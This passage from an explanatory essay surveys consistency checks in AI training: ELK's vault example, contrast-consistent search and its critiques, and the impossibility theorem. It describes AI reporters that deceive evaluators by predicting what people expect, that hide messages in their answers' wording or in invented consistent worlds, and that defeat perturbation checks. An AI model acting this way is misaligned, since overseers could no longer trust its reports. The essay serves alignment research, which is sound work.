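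Better evidence comes from giving the second network the reference explanations, which the first network had not written. The second network rebuilt 96.4% of the certificates without a wrong fact, and a network that routinely switched names would have failed. But the second network could still rebuild a correct certificate from a vague or faulty explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully exclude the possibility that the networks adapted to each other in this way.

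The paper's main result, 90.0%, comes from running the trained system with up to 37 settings. For some types of certificate, the system keeps the explanation from which the second network recovers the largest share of the facts. The paper calls 90.0% a lower bound on the share of faithful explanations because the second network wrongly rejects about 3.6% of good ones. That would follow only if the second network never accepted a bad explanation, and trying more settings gives bad explanations more chances to pass.

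### Safeguards for training

Freezing the backward model prevents it from learning a private code with the forward model. If it learned English elsewhere, it will interpret "sanctions screening" as sanctions screening, and the comparison will expose the switched names. However, the forward model can still learn to exploit the frozen model's mistakes. Chu and colleagues also kept G fixed when they searched for maps that would make it produce a chosen photograph.

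As in translation, using a frozen model from a different developer helps. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) tested a related reward that was higher when a second, frozen model assigned the response a higher probability. They used it to train a small Qwen model to follow instructions, then had other models compare its responses with the original model's. The trained model won 70.0% of the comparisons when a Gemma model from Google provided the reward, 63.0% when a copy of the original Qwen model did, and 55.8% when a model with random parameters did. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that longer training, which they didn't test, might simply make a model imitate the second model's style.

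Rodriguez and colleagues suggest resetting the backward network from time to time. Resetting it removes a private code only if the new network learns from independent examples, because a network that learns from the forward model's own explanations can pick up the same code again.

Having an outside model paraphrase the text before the backward model reads it is likely to remove information hidden in the exact choice or order of words. Researchers used paraphrasing to test natural language autoencoders after training, but paraphrasing during training also removes some of the reward for hiding information. It doesn't remove false claims, because an accurate paraphrase preserves them.

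Limiting the length of the intermediate text makes copying harder and leaves less room for hidden information. The limit has to be tight, since even the order of ten items in a list can encode almost 22 bits. But a tight limit can make explanations worse for people, because training will favour whatever helps the backward model most. For word problems, a simpler precaution is to give the backward step only the final answer, since a full solution might repeat the hidden number.

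None of these measures shows whether the answers are right. To measure accuracy, the developer needs anchors that are not used in the reward. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when accuracy peaks. With 200 problems, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the developer could notice a collapse but not a slow decline. The developer should then measure the final accuracy on a second set, because the first helped to choose the stopping point. Both sets need to resemble the questions people will ask, since a translation model that does well on German anchors may still have learned to copy its input when the target language is Fijian.

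## Whether a wrong model can always stay consistent

Problems with known answers let a developer notice when training has taught a model to pass a check without being right. For some questions, nobody knows the answer, so the developer has only the model's replies and whatever checks people can think of. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) asked what training would produce in that situation.

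Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check will also report it correctly. Everything else is *inaccessible*. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, because someone can wait and listen, but what she is thinking is not. A model that predicts her words well may also represent her thoughts, since they explain what she says, but it would still need extra machinery to describe them.

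Suppose a developer asks a model whether Alice is happy and rewards answers that sound plausible and fit together. The model could learn to put its representation of her mood into words, or it could learn to give whatever answer the developer will rate most highly, a policy Christiano calls BAD. The developer's ratings are accessible, so the model can learn to predict them. BAD may be simpler than honesty because it needs no new machinery for describing internal representations. BAD also gets more reward whenever the truth looks slightly wrong to the developer. A weak model would carry out this policy poorly because it would understand too little about the checks.

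### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a definite problem, known as ELK. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if a given plan is carried out. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it.

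To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen. The researchers would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure what happened, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right:

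- A *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and reports what they imply.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the plan and the video would believe, and reports that.

If a theft doesn't show on the screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Both get the same training score, so the score alone does not determine which one the developer gets. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

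### Comparing answers across many cases

One remedy Christiano and colleagues examined is to compare a reporter's answers across different plans. A person might find two almost identical plans and notice that the camera tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that plan may be reporting what people can see.

Their more detailed example uses correlations. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. The vault's AI has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. But some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see that a plan does this but don't know that it matters.

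For these plans, the direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time. It reports both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the two are unrelated (0.49 × 0.01). The human simulator reasons as a person would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations when the diamond looks safe. The diamond looks safe in about half of these plans, so the human simulator reports each explanation about 25% of the time. It reports both less than 1% of the time, but if the two were unrelated, it would report both about 6% of the time. An overseer who looked at many plans could spot this pattern and penalise it.

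To avoid the penalty, a bad reporter would have to take other plans into account when answering a question about one. With 1,000 plans, an overseer could compare 499,500 pairs or about 166 million triples, and the reporter can't predict which ones a random check will include. The direct translator can answer about each plan separately, because its answers already describe a single world.

The counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for suspicious-looking correlations, and changes enough answers to remove them. In the vault example, it would more often report tampering and a successful defence together. Christiano and colleagues ask whether such a cheating strategy exists and, if so, whether it takes less computation than direct translation.

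They suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. People choosing between theories that fit the same evidence also rely on other considerations, such as simplicity.

They argue that most of the cheating depends on how people model the world, so it need not take more computation as the predictor grows. The reporter must still know where people's expectations are wrong, such as how often these plans make the diamond look safe. Running a huge predictor many times to find these errors would take a lot of computation, but a smaller model might reveal the same ones. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, the reporter could run a model of size 2N many times and still use far less computation than a direct translator that had to read much of the predictor.

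They call the argument "very far from watertight", and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large advantage. Their standard is also unusually strict. They want a training method that works however the predictor works, so one conceivable case in which cheating takes little computation counts as a failure. Cheating could still take a lot of computation for the models developers actually train.

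### Answers that help another model

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the vault example, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several rely on the fact that a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the plan and the video are the same, so its answers contain no information about what the camera missed. A common proposal was therefore to reward the reporter when its answers help a second model guess the predictor's activations. Natural language autoencoders are trained in a similar way.

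The reporter could earn this reward by using a hidden channel, as CycleGAN did with its maps. It might choose between two wordings of the same answer, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Suppose the right answer to each of 20 such questions is "yes" 90% of the time. An honest answer then carries about 0.47 bits on average, but a reporter that ignores the truth can send a full bit with each answer. With 20 answers, it could distinguish about a million internal states without reporting anything true about the vault.

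A reporter limited to short, fixed answers can't encode a message in its wording, and if its answers must also be consistent, it can't choose each one separately. It could still encode the message in its choice of an entire imaginary world that fits the video. In the Alignment Research Center's example, it could use events on the dark side of the moon, which don't affect any answer about the vault. An overseer could leave out irrelevant questions, but tampering creates gaps in what people can observe, and the reporter could use even its answer about whether tampering occurred as part of the code.

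Proposals that only this counterexample could defeat still won prizes. Encoding a message in a complete and consistent world may take too much computation, and the organisation treats it as a substantial extra assumption that this can be done with little. Consistency checks are useful even if they can't prevent such messages, because they increase the computation needed to encode them.

Another prize-winning proposal was to change the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer, such as "the diamond is gone". The overseer then reruns the rest of the prediction and checks whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. A bad reporter could defeat this by monitoring one small part of the state. If that part is normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. If it has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of a hypothetical situation and answers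 as a person would about that situation. Altering that part is the smallest change that produces the new answer, so a search for the smallest change will find it. All the answers then pass the check, although the overseer has changed nothing that represents the diamond.

### Searching for truth inside a model

These reporters are imaginary, but researchers have tried to use consistency to find what real language models represent as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one version is right. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average for each answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less. It then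 trains a *probe*, a small classifier that turns activations into probabilities. If p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that gives 50% for everything, which would also make the first term zero. Training doesn't use the correct answers.

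Across ten sets of questions and five models that are now old, the probes trained without the right answers were correct 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% accuracy, and probes trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe could detect something in the activations that the model's output no longer reflected.

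However, swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the formula unchanged, so consistency alone doesn't show which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one. The researchers used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which requires some known answers. They also outline a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined with "and".

Truth is also far from the only thing that satisfies the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can do so perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h scores

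(h + 1 − h − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the best possible score. The proof shows that such a probe exists in principle, but a simple probe may be unable to compute h from the activations, and training may not find it.

The researchers therefore tested what training finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added, and the method did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In another experiment, each prompt included a statement such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes might only have detected whether the opinion and the proposed answer used the same word.

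A third experiment makes that explanation less likely. The prompt included examples in which Alice misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't state her opinion of the new text. Nearly half the probes misclassified texts about companies the way Alice would have, but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

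Contrast-consistent search also agreed closely with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and has no consistency requirement. This suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little to the results. The agreement is weaker evidence against richer checks, because contrast-consistent search uses only the relation between a statement and its negation.

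Farquhar and colleagues expect richer checks to have a similar problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, religions and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as coherent as its own. Burns had argued that few features would represent such coherent beliefs, so people could examine them one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many.

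### Repairs and harder tests

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an attempt to remove distracting features by grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately. Contrast-consistent search can fail even when there is no obvious distraction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that it doesn't reliably find a good solution on every dataset.

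Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, required much more agreement among a model's judgments. Their method labels a whole set of claims true or false so that the model can predict each label from all the others. It also enforces simple rules, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be right. On tests of school mathematics and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. In telling which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

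The method did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, a rule the model had no basis for connecting with quality. Agreement among the labels seems to recover a concept that is already salient to the model, and in the successful tests that concept happened to be the right one.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on three challenges. The first uses data in which another concept is more prominent than the one being asked about. When asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The other two challenges are training data that consists mostly of correct examples, and questions with no objective answer. None of the methods, including a variant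 of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less computation, did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several predictors, or adding easy examples with known answers, helped only partly.

### True under some interpretation

Mathematical logic gives a more general reason to doubt that consistency checks will expose a wrong reporter. A reporter can be treated as a dictionary that links English words to parts of the predictor's state. Suppose the predictor represents a stolen diamond and an egg that is still in the vault, and people expect to hear that the diamond is in the vault. If the dictionary links "diamond" to the egg, "the diamond is in the vault" is true under that dictionary. Asking whether the diamond is hard exposes the mistake only if "hard" keeps its usual meaning, and the dictionary could link that word to some property of the egg.

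Gödel's completeness theorem shows that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", any set of sentences that doesn't contradict itself is true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore follow its dictionary faithfully and still give only the answers people expect. Asking more questions can't settle what the words mean if every word is open to reinterpretation. Researchers would need other evidence, such as which parts of the predictor respond to diamonds or how those parts formed during training.

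This objection also leaves open how complicated a wrong dictionary would have to be to stay consistent, because the theorem doesn't cover that. Eggs and diamonds behave differently in thousands of ways. A dictionary that confuses them needs an adjustment for each difference that someone asks about, while the correct dictionary needs none.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem precisely with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and which facts are available for each decision. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so the reward can't depend on it directly. The system's answer y to a question about an unknown Y is honest if

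Pr(Y = y, given what it observes) ≥ Pr(Y = z, given what it observes)

for every alternative z, where the probabilities are the system's own. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator considers most likely.

They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, a training method may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes outside the training data. For example, engineers might label simple programs perfectly but miss subtle faults in harder ones. A system trained on the simple programs could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineers would say.

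The title overstates this second theorem, which covers only training methods that don't prefer one system over another when both perform equally well. A method that also penalised computation, or looked inside the system, could prefer one. The theorem also proves only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the people asking the questions describe the world with the same variables, so the problem of choosing a dictionary doesn't arise.

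*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality of the evaluator each time, and then asking it during use for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had earlier objected to a similar idea. The model might learn how each real evaluator behaves, and because no ideal evaluator supplied training data, nothing would determine what the model does when asked to satisfy one.

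### The cost of a consistent lie

The best argument for consistency checks is that lying takes extra work. Christiano pointed out that a model following BAD first works out what is true and then decides what to say. Reporting the truth skips the second step, and loses no reward if the developer set up training well. A large number of unpredictable checks makes the second step harder, because the model must find a story that passes all of them.

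However, developers can't simply train the model that uses the least computation, because preferring simple models also helps them get capable ones. Honest answers can also take a lot of computation. Suppose the predictor represents a room as individual atoms, and someone asks how many people are in it. The direct translator has to work out which atoms make up people, while the human simulator needs only the plan, the predicted video and ordinary human reasoning.

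A penalty on computation can even favour the wrong answer. In another version of the vault example, a thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the predictor has worked out the first step, it has determined what people will believe but not what will happen to the diamond. A reporter penalised for computation can stop there and report that the diamond is safe, while an honest reporter has to wait for more of the prediction.

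Christiano and colleagues still found the computational approach more promising than the other penalties they had considered until then. The human simulator needs little computation only if human reasoning about the training cases can be reproduced with little computation. A developer might find cases that are hard to reason about from the video but easy for a reporter that can look up what happened. Nobody had a method for finding such cases, and the report left the idea unresolved. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some method solves the problem in every case.

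The argument that lying consistently takes extra work applies only to a model that works out the truth and then hides it. A mistaken model doesn't have to maintain a false account alongside the true one. The program that computed 6x instead of 3x passed every test of linearity without any extra work. Human simulators fall between these cases, because the mistaken human view of the vault may already be fairly coherent, so the reporter doesn't have to invent a coherent account.

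Separating the models doesn't necessarily stop them from giving consistent wrong answers, because two human simulators can agree by predicting the same person's beliefs. Christiano suggested asking two models that can't communicate for a consistent story, since the truth might be the easiest thing for them to agree on, but he thought this particular scheme was unlikely to work. Debate uses isolated copies for a related reason.

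If they had to use a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and reject any plan for which even one reported tampering. A human simulator would normally report only tampering that people can see, so a lone warning may come from the only reporter that translates directly. That reasoning fails if the developer has rewarded the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another, and the precaution doesn't help if every reporter is a human simulator.
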